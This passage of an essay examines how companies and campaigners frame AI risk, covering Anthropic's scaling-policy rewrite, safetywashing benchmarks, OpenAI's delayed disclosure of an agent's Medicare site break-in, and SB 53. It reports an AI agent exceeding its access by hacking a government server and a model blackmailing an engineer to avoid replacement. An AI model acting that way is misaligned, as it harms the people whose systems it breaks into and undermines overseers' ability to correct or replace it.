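| To pause when its safeguards lag behind its models (2023) | Training on without the safeguards |
| To publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months (2026) | Seven months without a report |
| To delay while it has a "significant lead" and can't make a strong case for safety (2026) | Carrying on although it knows it is well ahead |
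| To take "a number of systematic measures" so that its Claude models follow their written principles (2026) | Hard to say |

The vague promise in the last row isn't necessarily an evasion. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model will behave safely, so a precise promise might claim more than the company could deliver. Anthropic says it will openly grade its own progress towards such goals, which is better than nothing, though the company also sets the standard it grades itself against.

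### Safety scores that track ability

Companies also reassure people with test results. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren and colleagues, takes its name from greenwashing, which means making a business look kinder to the environment than it is. The researchers studied safety benchmarks, standard tests that score a model on qualities such as truthfulness. They combined each model's results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single score for general ability, and checked how closely its safety scores followed. Across dozens of models, many safety scores rose with ability and with the amount of computing used in training. A company could therefore train a bigger model, do no extra safety work, and truthfully announce a better safety score.

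Suppose that, across many models, truthfulness scores rise one point for every point gained in ability. A company's old model scored 60 on both, and its new one scores 80 for ability and 81 for truthfulness. The company can advertise a 21-point gain in truthfulness, but 20 of those points came with the extra ability, and only one can be credited to its safety work.

This doesn't show that any company misled people on purpose, and users do benefit when a more capable model tells them fewer falsehoods. But greater capability also brings new dangers, such as skill at breaking into computers, and a safety score that just rises with capability can't show whether safety is keeping up. Ren and colleagues proposed counting work as safety research only if its progress can be measured separately from general improvements in capability.

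Some published scores have since worsened. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3 model made things up in 33 per cent of its answers to questions about public figures, twice the rate of the older o1. Other tests have become inconclusive. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. It could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk of its models helping someone make a weapon was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high.

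### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and higher levels required stronger protection against theft and misuse. The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it couldn't meet the requirements in time, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so.

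The company also wrote in a footnote that the danger from other companies' models did not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It could imagine substantially loosening the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, but only after consulting governments. It repeated the pledge in its statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit that autumn.

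The pledge reassured people well beyond Anthropic's customers. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI counts 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks, and describes the frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

The company began to cut back the policy in March 2025, when it dropped its promise to define each safety level before training models at the level below. On 14 May it narrowed the security standard for level 3, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Later that month it applied its level 3 protections for the first time. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum that May was titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. "Quietly" is only partly fair to these two changes, because the company listed both in the policy's changelog and gave reasons. It argued,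 for instance, that the danger at level 3 came mainly from large numbers of users rather than the few employees able to steal a model. But hardly anyone reads a changelog, and a company that weakens a standard just before it has to meet it should expect suspicion.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Nine months later, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

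Anthropic now promises to delay its most capable models if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match them, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a convincing case for safety. Neither condition covers a close race against at least one careless rival. The company says such a race had "not yet arisen" but thinks it likely. In the example of ten developers, each would slow down if six others did. Anthropic's condition for a close race is harder to meet, because one careless competitor releases it from the promise.

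The company gave several reasons. Its tests couldn't clearly show when a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Politicians had turned towards competitiveness, and the protections the company had in mind for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a RAND report that calls the security needed to keep out the most capable states "currently not possible".

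That last reason is weaker than it sounds. The pledge was meant for the case where Anthropic could not build the safeguards, and in 2023 the company had warned that meeting the higher levels might require technical breakthroughs. A better argument is that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. This is the China argument applied to other developers, and it needs the same kind of evidence that stopping would lose something important. Anthropic could have made this argument in 2023, when it took the opposite view of its own models. But it could have sincerely changed its mind after watching its competitors and Congress for two and a half years.

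In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed the change openly. It published the new text on the day it took effect, and wrote in the introduction that it "cannot commit" to following its own industry-wide recommendations alone. Its announcement was gentler. It does not use the word "pause", and its closing summary covers what the new version adds without mentioning the pledge that it drops. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported in its first sentence that the company had dropped the pledge, and quoted an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

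It is harder to say whether Anthropic misled people in 2023. If it meant the pledge, it didn't lie, and the policy, which had reached version 3.4 by 8 July 2026, always let the board change the rules. But the company had told readers to expect mostly incremental changes. A promise to stop also matters most when stopping would hurt, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before that point. Officials who felt less urgency about regulation because of the pledge, or staff who joined because of it, had treated a statement of present intentions as a guarantee.

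### The Medicare breach

After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI searched the records of billions of earlier agent runs for similar cases. One of the cases it found was in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of government emails and messages that a minister released to parliament in November.

OpenAI asked an agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent failed to get private data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics website run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data.

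| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | At OpenAI | In Australia |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in, and the company doesn't notice | Nobody notices |
| 12 August | The security team has a record of the breach by now | Nobody knows |
| 10 September | The security team emails Services Australia | The email goes unnoticed until the next afternoon |
| 15 September | – | Services Australia confirms the flaw and takes the site offline |
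| 19 September | Staff hold several discussions with the agency | The prime minister's office finds out |
| 6 October | Its chief strategy officer apologises in person | A parliamentary inquiry questions him |

OpenAI wrote to the agency 83 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after its own staff recorded it. The website stayed online the whole time, so anyone else who found the flaw could have used it during the roughly five weeks after OpenAI knew of it.

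OpenAI's email was accurate as far as anyone has shown, but its tone was very calm. OpenAI sent it to an address where members of the public report security problems, and called the matter a "security vulnerability". It wrote that a model had "identified a way to make the server carry out instructions", which could describe a helpful researcher as easily as an intruder, though it also listed what the model had read and done. Services Australia handled the message like any other tip-off. Staff found it in a daily check of the inbox nearly 36 hours later and rated the impact as low. A blunter email would have given them more reason to hurry, though they might not have acted any faster.

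OpenAI added that its review had found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records. That was true and useful to know, but how reassuring it is depends on how thorough the review was. On 18 September officials sent their minister a briefing that included nearly the same sentence, which made the assurance look like the government's own finding. That day the agency's security team was still going through its logs to check that the model had done no more than OpenAI described.

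### When silence misleads

Nobody has shown that OpenAI lied about Medicare, but people can also mislead by saying nothing, as Noggle's charity did when it left out how much of the money went on overhead. Silence misleads when the audience would expect to be told if something had happened. If a neighbour who always tells you when your car lights are on says nothing, you assume they are off.

On 26 August OpenAI published its report on the Hugging Face attack, and on 3 September it began to release a new model, GPT-6 Astra. A customer or official assessing the release could reasonably have assumed that the company had at least warned the victims of any other break-ins it knew about. Services Australia, one of those victims, had heard nothing. A delayed warning is a temporary omission, and the harm depends on what people decide in the meantime. In this case, the agency kept its website running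 because it had no reason to take it down.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney to explain. He told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, from the Kenyan broadcaster KBC, reports that he also said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. Both explanations are believable. Early accounts of a break-in are often wrong, and a company that raises a false alarm will find people less willing to listen next time. But Kwon himself concluded that "it is better to inform even with partial information".

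After OpenAI sent its email, the government helped keep the matter quiet. On 18 September a staffer in the minister's office saw news that OpenAI had disclosed six other incidents, and asked whether the company would publish this one. Services Australia's security chief replied that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without mutual consent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the incident less than two weeks before the October hearing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

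OpenAI told Australia late, and the public found out even later. The news about the six incidents included OpenAI's own timetable for going public, which allowed six working days for cases that were ready and 12 for those that needed a minor investigation. Under that timetable, the Medicare breach would have been public by the end of August unless it needed a major investigation. OpenAI took about 20 working days just to send the email.

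### Bad news the companies published themselves

Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI hadn't reported it. A company set on deceiving people would have said nothing. OpenAI has instead informed more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. It said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on the search, using about 7,000 processors to go through 50 petabytes of records.

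OpenAI's conduct also changed. Kwon promised that the company would notify victims even before it understood an incident, and when an agent broke into a New South Wales government system shortly before the hearing, OpenAI told the state within 48 hours. The delay had fallen from weeks to two days, which is better evidence than the apology.

Companies have also published unflattering results about their models. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a public report on the model's abilities and risks, describes an invented scenario in which the model learned that engineers were about to replace it and that one of them was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail that engineer in 84 per cent of runs, even when the replacement shared its values. Critics of "doom trolling" would call this advertising, because it makes the product sound formidable. But if publishing an alarming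 result counts as marketing and withholding it counts as a cover-up, companies will be faulted whatever they do. A fairer test is whether a company also publishes results that are merely embarrassing, as OpenAI did when it reported that its o3 model made up answers about public figures.

Giving up money is even stronger evidence. OpenAI delayed its own products by pausing training for two weeks in August. The Associated Press reported that in late September it paused training of its latest models again and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests. OpenAI shelved that model in September, whereas a company that used safety testing purely for show would have released it.

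None of this excuses not telling Services Australia for a month, though it does make deliberate concealment less likely. These facts also come mostly from the companies' own searches and tests. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government sites. This is better than a general assurance because the company described its search, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat it. Altman asked senators for independent auditors in 2023, and such auditors could check this kind of claim.

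### Does calm language prevent panic?

Companies and governments can argue that alarm itself does harm. Australians might have stopped trusting Medicare over an incident that, as far as anyone knows, exposed no patient's records. Publishing a security flaw before it is fixed also shows criminals where to look, so researchers usually keep it secret while the system's owner repairs it.

Those researchers, however, tell the owner straight away. Their custom supports the public silence after 10 September, at least until the website went offline, but not the silence before that date. A private warning to the agency on 12 August could not have frightened the public, who would have known nothing about it.

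Fear of panic is often exaggerated. Enrico Quarantelli, a sociologist who studied disasters for decades, found that mass panic was rare even in fires and earthquakes, and that people mostly behaved sensibly and helped each other. Officials who withhold bad news to prevent panic may cause more distrust than the news would have. In Australia the delay became a large part of the story, and Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by it.

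### Putting the five questions to both companies

The evidence supports both companies' assurances fairly well. Anthropic had reported real work on its safeguards, and OpenAI's account of the breach has held up so far. Both companies spoke under their own names, although officials repeated OpenAI's "no evidence" finding without naming the source.

Companies give assurances to gain trust, and how much they deserve depends on their record. In 2023 it was reasonable to think somewhat better of a company that promised to pause. After February 2026 Anthropic no longer made that promise, so anyone who hadn't noticed the change was still trusting it for that reason. Australians don't seem to have been easily reassured. In a JWS Research survey in August, before they knew about the breach, 44 per cent saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity.

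OpenAI does worst on leaving people options. While it stayed silent, Services Australia couldn't choose to take the website down, and other governments couldn't check their own systems for the same kind of intrusion. Anthropic's new policy does better on this than its announcement because it sets out what the whole industry should do alongside what the company plans to do alone, so readers can see the gap and ask a government to close it.

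It is harder to tell whether either company cared if its audience understood. On Noggle's account, neither manipulated anyone if its staff believed that calm was warranted, and Kwon's description of people treating the breach as a technical matter suggests that OpenAI's staff did. Klenk would compare each message with the one the company would have sent if it had wanted people to see their reasons. In that case, Anthropic would have begun by saying that it no longer promised to pause if its safeguards weren't ready, and then explained why. OpenAI would have told Services Australia in August that one of its agents had broken into the Medicare statistics site, that the hole was still open, and that the agency should take the site down that day.

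## Laws against misleading statements about AI risk

A company that misleads people about the dangers of its AI may now be breaking the law. California's SB 53, a transparency law that Anthropic supported, took effect in January 2026 and bans developers from making certain misleading statements about risk. New York's RAISE Act contains nearly the same ban and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has long been able to act against companies that deceive their customers.

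### What SB 53 forbids

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. It prohibits all developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their own models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

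The law applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 calculations. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Investors, lobbyists, journalists and campaigners can't break either ban, because they don't train models.

"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The law would cover a false claim that a model couldn't help anyone make a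 pathogen, but not a false claim that a chatbot is safe for children.

The legislature did not define "materially". In American consumer law, a false claim is usually material if it is likely to affect a customer's decision. Under that standard, a developer would probably not be liable for giving the wrong date for a safety test, but might be for giving the wrong result. But SB 53 is meant to inform the public and the government as well as customers, so a court might also have to consider whether a statement would have affected an official's decision to investigate or a legislator's vote.

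The bans exempt company statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a chief executive sincerely tells reporters that his company's safeguards cannot fail, but he has never read the test reports, which describe several failures. Under Noggle's account, he didn't manipulate anyone, because he was sincere. SB 53's exemption probably wouldn't protect his company, because it wasn't reasonable to say this without reading the reports.

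According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, late amendments added this exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The amount depends on how serious the violation is. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a far smaller share. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and it applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that lies about catastrophic risk breaks SB 53 but faces no fine under it.

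The Attorney General first has to find out that a statement was false. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, criticises the law for having no systematic way to check compliance and relying on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. SB 53 does bar developers from punishing safety staff who report violations to the state. Large developers must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Officials could compare these summaries with what the company tells the public, though the office has to limit who sees them.

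SB 53 allows a company to weaken its framework, but the company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law allows changes like Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its scaling policy.

### New York's law and the FTC

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's two bans and the good-faith exception almost word for word. It covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate in New York. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, only the Attorney General can sue.

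California asks a large developer to describe how it "approaches" topics such as testing and outside review, while New York asks it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The difference could matter because the more detail a company has to publish, the easier it is to show that it didn't do what it claimed.

The FTC's power is much older and broader. Federal law forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone. Companies are also supposed to have a reasonable basis before they make a factual claim. But the agency protects consumers rather than voters, has no power over most nonprofits, and usually can't fine a company for a first deception.

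A senior FTC official confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating AI companies over alleged unfair or deceptive acts, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI legal demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, cites an unnamed source who said that the FTC wanted marketing materials as well as documents about security incidents, and planned to make executives testify. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). If the source is right about the marketing materials, the agency is interested in what the companies promised as well as what their models did. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, noted at the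 start of October that the FTC had not announced finding any violation.

### Complaints so far

The Midas Project, the watchdog whose publication later traced the paid influencers, made the first known allegation under SB 53 in February 2026. The allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI classed as a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's published framework called for extra safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI seemed to have released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

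OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said it had clarified the meaning in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model. OpenAI read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods, and it had concluded from tests and the judgment of its internal experts that this model couldn't. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the framework didn't look ambiguous to him.

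The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and no penalty or ruling seems to have followed. The dispute shows how a vaguely worded framework can protect a company, which can satisfy the easier of two plausible meanings and say in good faith, and perhaps reasonably, that it kept its promise. The Midas Project responds that OpenAI should have settled the meaning before releasing the model.

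Larger cases have relied on older laws. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Curi reports that they accuse the company of misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

On 16 November California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. He alleges that the company "misled and endangered the public" by testing, without adequate safeguards, models it knew to be dangerous. He also accuses it of creating a public nuisance and breaking a general law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Pho (2026) had already reported, in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI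 hacks*, that SB 53 did not cover the attack, which may be why Bonta turned to other laws. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot". After Bonta demanded documents in September, the company said it had strengthened its safeguards, notified the organisations affected and published its findings, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. No court has yet ruled on Bonta's allegations.

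### Four invented statements

Suppose a large developer is about to release a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. The table shows how the laws would probably treat four statements about the model.

| Speaker and statement | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | FTC |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: "Outside experts have tested our safeguards" (nobody has) | Illegal | Probably deceptive |
| Developer: "Safety is our priority" | Legal | Legal |
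| Developer: "There is a one in ten chance that this model will help someone kill thousands" (its own staff estimate one in 10,000) | Probably illegal | Deceptive only if it is likely to mislead customers |
| Campaigner: the same warning, knowing the staff's estimate | Not covered | Not covered in most cases |

The claim about testing is the easiest case, because it concerns how the company manages a catastrophic risk and the company's records would show that it is false. The claim could be illegal even if it were true. If outside experts had tested the safeguards and got past them in four of ten attempts, a company that mentioned the test but not the result would be misleading people.

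A company's claim that "safety is our priority" is too vague for anyone to prove false, and courts and the FTC generally assume that customers don't rely on such boasts. The statement might become evidence in a wider case if internal messages showed managers cancelling safety tests to meet a launch date, but any specific claim the company had made about those tests would put it at greater legal risk.

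The exaggerated warning could break SB 53 because the bans cover false statements about catastrophic risk, whether they overstate the danger to impress investors or understate it to calm regulators. The good-faith exception might protect a chief executive who believed the higher figure and could explain why he disagreed with his staff. He could also avoid the problem by talking about AI in general, since the bans cover only risk from the developer's own models. Most of the warnings that Newport calls doom trolling are about AI in general.

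The campaigner is free to repeat the warning even though he knows that the company's staff think its risk estimate is a thousand times too high. People who play down the risk have the same freedom. SB 53 doesn't apply to Andreessen's essays, the paid posts about "AI doomers" or the slogan that a safety bill would let China take the lead.

### Why most manipulation stays legal

Most manipulative techniques don't involve false statements. A developer could broadcast the film of the smiling child and the robot without breaking SB 53, because it contains no claim that anyone could check. Under SB 53, a developer could also tell the public that nobody can stop AI, since that isn't a statement about the risk from its models.

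Motive matters less in law than it does to Klenk or Frankfurt. Under SB 53, a speaker's state of mind becomes relevant only after someone has shown that the statement was false or misleading. A company does nothing illegal by claiming that its safeguards work if they do, even if it would have made the same claim whatever the tests found.

A 2003 Supreme Court case shows how a message can be manipulative without being illegally deceptive. Illinois had accused a fundraising company of telling donors that much of their money would go to veterans, when the company kept 85 cents of every dollar. The court allowed the state to sue for fraud over what the fundraisers had said, but made clear that merely keeping quiet about their share would not have been fraud. The charity in Noggle's example, which he considers manipulative because it leaves out its overhead, would therefore probably be safe from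 a fraud suit.

The gap also has a practical cause. A judge can compare a claim about testing with the test records. But to decide whether a film made viewers too calm, she would first have to decide how worried people ought to be about AI, and experts disagree about that.

### Free speech

The First Amendment limits American governments' power to punish false statements. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, in the case of a man who had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor. In 2016 a federal appeals court struck down Ohio's law against false statements in election campaigns. Both courts accepted that lies can do harm, but they were wary of letting officials decide what is true.

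That worry applies strongly to AI. In September 2026 President Trump called warnings about its dangers a "HOAX". If a federal law had banned misleading warnings by campaigners, his administration could have enforced it against people whose views it dislikes. A state attorney general who expected catastrophe could have used a ban on misleading reassurance against sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor. People on either side may be wrong, but fining them would make it harder for others to find out which side is.

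Advertising has less protection, and governments may ban commercial claims that are false or misleading. The Supreme Court gave two reasons in 1976. A seller can check facts about its own product more easily than anyone else can, and because it profits from advertising, fear of the law is unlikely to stop it. Both reasons apply to a developer describing its own safeguards, but not to a campaigner, who can't look inside the company and may not be able to afford a lawyer.

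A company's statements in a public debate are harder to classify. In the 1990s critics accused Nike of mistreating workers in Asian factories, and the company answered in press releases and letters. An activist named Marc Kasky sued, claiming the answers were false, and in 2002 California's highest court ruled four to three that they were commercial speech. One dissenting judge objected that Nike's critics could say what they liked while Nike risked being sued. The US Supreme Court took up the case but dismissed it without deciding the question, and the two sides then settled.

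An essay by a chief executive about whether AI will kill everyone is less like an advertisement than Nike's letters were. SB 53 covers any "statement" by a developer, so if California sued a company over such an essay, the company could argue that the law was punishing political speech. No court seems to have ruled on this yet.

Even if the law survives, it might make companies say less about AI risk. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the ban gives AI companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. A cautious lawyer might well advise that, and the public would then lose honest warnings along with false assurances. Large developers can't stay completely silent, though, because SB 53 requires them to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results whenever they release a new model.

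## Whether both sides are held to the same standard

American law leaves the public to judge most messages about AI risk, whether they frighten people or calm them. The table compares messages that lower concern on the five questions, with warnings of catastrophe in the last row. The column on truth is based on the speakers' conduct, since no one can directly observe what they believe.

| Message | Evidence | Source | Emotion | Options | Care for truth |
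|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A safety bill lets China lead" | Weak | Sometimes behind a neutral name | Some fear of China is fair | Two outcomes only | Much the same warning against many laws |
| Paid influencer posts | Varies by article | Hidden | Trust that a client has bought | Varies by article | Little reason to check |
| "AI can't be stopped" | Good for published algorithms, weak for future systems | Clear at first, lost in repetition | Resignation, too early | Nearly all closed | Some speakers also warn that rules would slow AI |
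| Andreessen's essays | Good on jobs and nuclear power, thin on cults and murder | Signed | Hope fits, contempt doesn't | Full speed or disaster | Probably sincere, but labels replace reasons |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | Good on slow economic change, thinner on control | Signed | Title calmer than the argument | Mostly open | Makes predictions that could fail |
| Company assurances | Mostly accurate, with gaps | Signed | Sometimes too calm | Closed while OpenAI kept silent | Unclear |
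| Warnings of catastrophe | Many experts share the worry, but details are often missing | Usually signed | Sometimes outruns the evidence | From "pass this law" to "nothing will help" | Often sincere, sometimes convenient |

The most common fault is closing off options. The slogan against SB 1047, the genie and Andreessen's essays all leave people aware of fewer choices than they have, and so did OpenAI's silence about the Medicare breach. Some warnings do the same, such as the MIRI text that presents a global halt as the only way out. A speaker can do this without lying or hiding anything, which may be why it happens so often.

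Hidden interests are less common, because most of these speakers sign what they write and anyone can look up what they own. The exceptions are paid posts and groups with neutral names, and both sides use groups that don't have to name their donors. Attacks on motive are very common. Andreessen describes people who warn about AI as bootleggers and cultists, while critics of Anthropic call its warnings a sales pitch.

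The messages differ most in how far an outsider can check them. Anyone can look up how many chips the US and China have, but only OpenAI could search its own agents' records. A developer's warning about a model it hasn't released is also hard for outsiders to check.

These answers can't show which side manipulates more. Six of the rows cover messages that lower concern, and critics had already objected to most of them. The last row groups together very different messages that raise concern, from a one-sentence statement about extinction to Jack Clark's comparison of AI to a creature in the dark.

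### Keeping the technique and swapping the conclusion

People tend to judge a technique by whose side it helps. Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017), in *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, showed 462 American adults five "nudges", which are ways of steering behaviour without banning anything or changing its price. One was telling people what others in their position do. Some participants read that officials could use it to get more high earners to claim tax breaks, and others read that it could be used to get more people on low incomes to claim food assistance.

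The researchers then asked everyone to put the example aside and say how ethical, coercive and manipulative the technique was in general. Both liberals and conservatives had a higher opinion of a nudge after an example that matched their own politics. The gap was 0.62 standard deviations for people who called themselves very liberal, a fairly large difference, and 0.26 for the very conservative. A group of 107 senior state and local officials showed a similar bias when they judged a single nudge. Participants' politics made no difference to their ratings when they saw no example or sponsor.

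Nobody has run this experiment on messages about AI, but people probably wouldn't judge those any more fairly. The same-standard test is a simple precaution in which readers imagine the same technique supporting the opposite conclusion and see whether their verdict changes.

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested a similar exercise in *Considering the opposite*, where people evaluated research on the death penalty. They told some to be as fair as a judge or juror, and others to ask at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result (the wording is reprinted in Mind Hacks' *How to overcome bias*, 2017). The second instruction reduced bias more. This may be partly because people look harder for flaws in arguments they already disagree with, as Edwards and Smith (1996) found, and so can feel thorough while examining only one side.

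"Act now or we all die" and "build now or China wins" use the same technique. Each names a disaster, sets a deadline and offers only one way to avoid it. Someone who calls the first fear-mongering and the second realism has to point to a difference in the evidence. One difference is that Chinese AI companies exist and superintelligence doesn't, but the claim that a Chinese lead would be a lasting disaster also depends on AI that nobody has built. Both slogans would be better if they said what to do and what would happen if people waited a year to do it.

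"Trust us, the danger is grave" and "trust us, the danger is small" both ask people to believe a company about something they can't see. Swapping one for the other reveals a real difference, because we usually give more weight to people who admit things that hurt them, and a company that calls its own product dangerous may lose customers. The difference shrinks if the warning also attracts investors, as critics say Anthropic's warnings do. Warnings are also harder to refute, since one accident can refute an assurance but no number of quiet years can refute a warning that something might happen. Outside testers could settle much of this in both cases.

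Critics also insult both sides. *AI Doomer Doublethink*, a newsletter essay, divides people who warn about AI into "true believers" and "grifters", though its author admits that this isn't a charitable or widely accepted description. Clarke, in *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic*, says that accelerationism feels "vaguely psychopathic" and thinks this helps explain why the public is uneasy about it. If a reader enjoys one of these insults and resents the other, her reaction reflects her own sympathies and isn't evidence about AI.

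The test checks techniques, not whether a claim is true. "Get out now or you'll die" is good advice in a burning building and bad advice in a safe one, even though the words and the fear are the same. If your verdict changes when the conclusion does, the test shows only that you need a reason for the change, such as the fire in this example.

### Has anyone counted?

No study seems to have coded hundreds of messages from both sides with the same scheme, which could show which techniques each side uses more. According to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), large-scale research on how people talk about AI is still fairly small. The paper reviews an analysis of 30 years of New York Times coverage that found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hope for benefits such as better healthcare. *Memes > Doom* used language models to sort 2026 videos about AI, with more than two billion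 views in total, into positive and negative, and calls sentiment "a crude object". Cheerful and gloomy messages can both be honest, so neither analysis shows whether a message is manipulative.

The closest thing to such a study is *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025), which examined what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI's risks and effects. Language models broke each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises, and labelled each premise as a fact, forecast, cause, definition or value. The models then compared optimistic with pessimistic conclusions to find where the arguments differed.

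On existential risk, they judged that 82 per cent of 9,182 such pairs contradicted each other. Causes accounted for about 40 per cent of the basic disagreements, forecasts for 26 per cent, facts for 19 per cent and values for 11 per cent, although facts made up 39 per cent of the premises. For example, Yann LeCun expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative AI much as spam filters block junk mail. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, compares guaranteeing its safety to keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a hundred years. Both think extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

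Within each topic, optimists and pessimists relied on a similar mix of premises. Pessimists gave slightly more premises per conclusion (5.85, against 5.47), and the researchers suggest this may be because they felt they had more to explain on that podcast. Speakers of all views left some premises unstated, and 76 per cent of conclusions depended on at least one of these.

This is some evidence against the idea that one side reasons and the other manipulates. But Koçak and colleagues didn't judge whether any premise was sound, and guests who talk for hours on a technical podcast are unlike people who write advertisements. The models that coded the arguments included one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, which both have a stake in the debate. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 sampled arguments without reservation, which suggests that the models at least reported accurately what people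 had said.

A study of manipulation should choose messages by a rule, such as the most viewed advertisements, speeches and essays on each side in one year, so that nobody could pick the other side's worst. It could borrow some categories from *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense* (2025), which instructs a language model to look for 14 propaganda techniques. These include name-calling, which covers "doomer", and phrases that discourage thought, such as "it is what it is", which is close to "AI is inevitable". The paper's definition of an appeal to fear fits both "we all die" and "China wins". The study would also need a category for reassurance that goes beyond the evidence, or it would catch frightening messages and miss soothing ones.

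*PropaInsight* (2024) also codes the emotions a text arouses and the intent behind it. Intent is hard to infer from a text, so coders could instead record conduct, such as whether the speaker disclosed who was paying them and corrected their errors.

The coders would also need to not know which side a message was on, because the bias in the nudge experiments vanished once the researchers removed the political cues. They could read "this technology will ruin us" and "this rule will ruin us" with "technology" and "rule" blanked out. Coders would still recognize famous lines, so the study should use coders from both camps and report how often they disagree.

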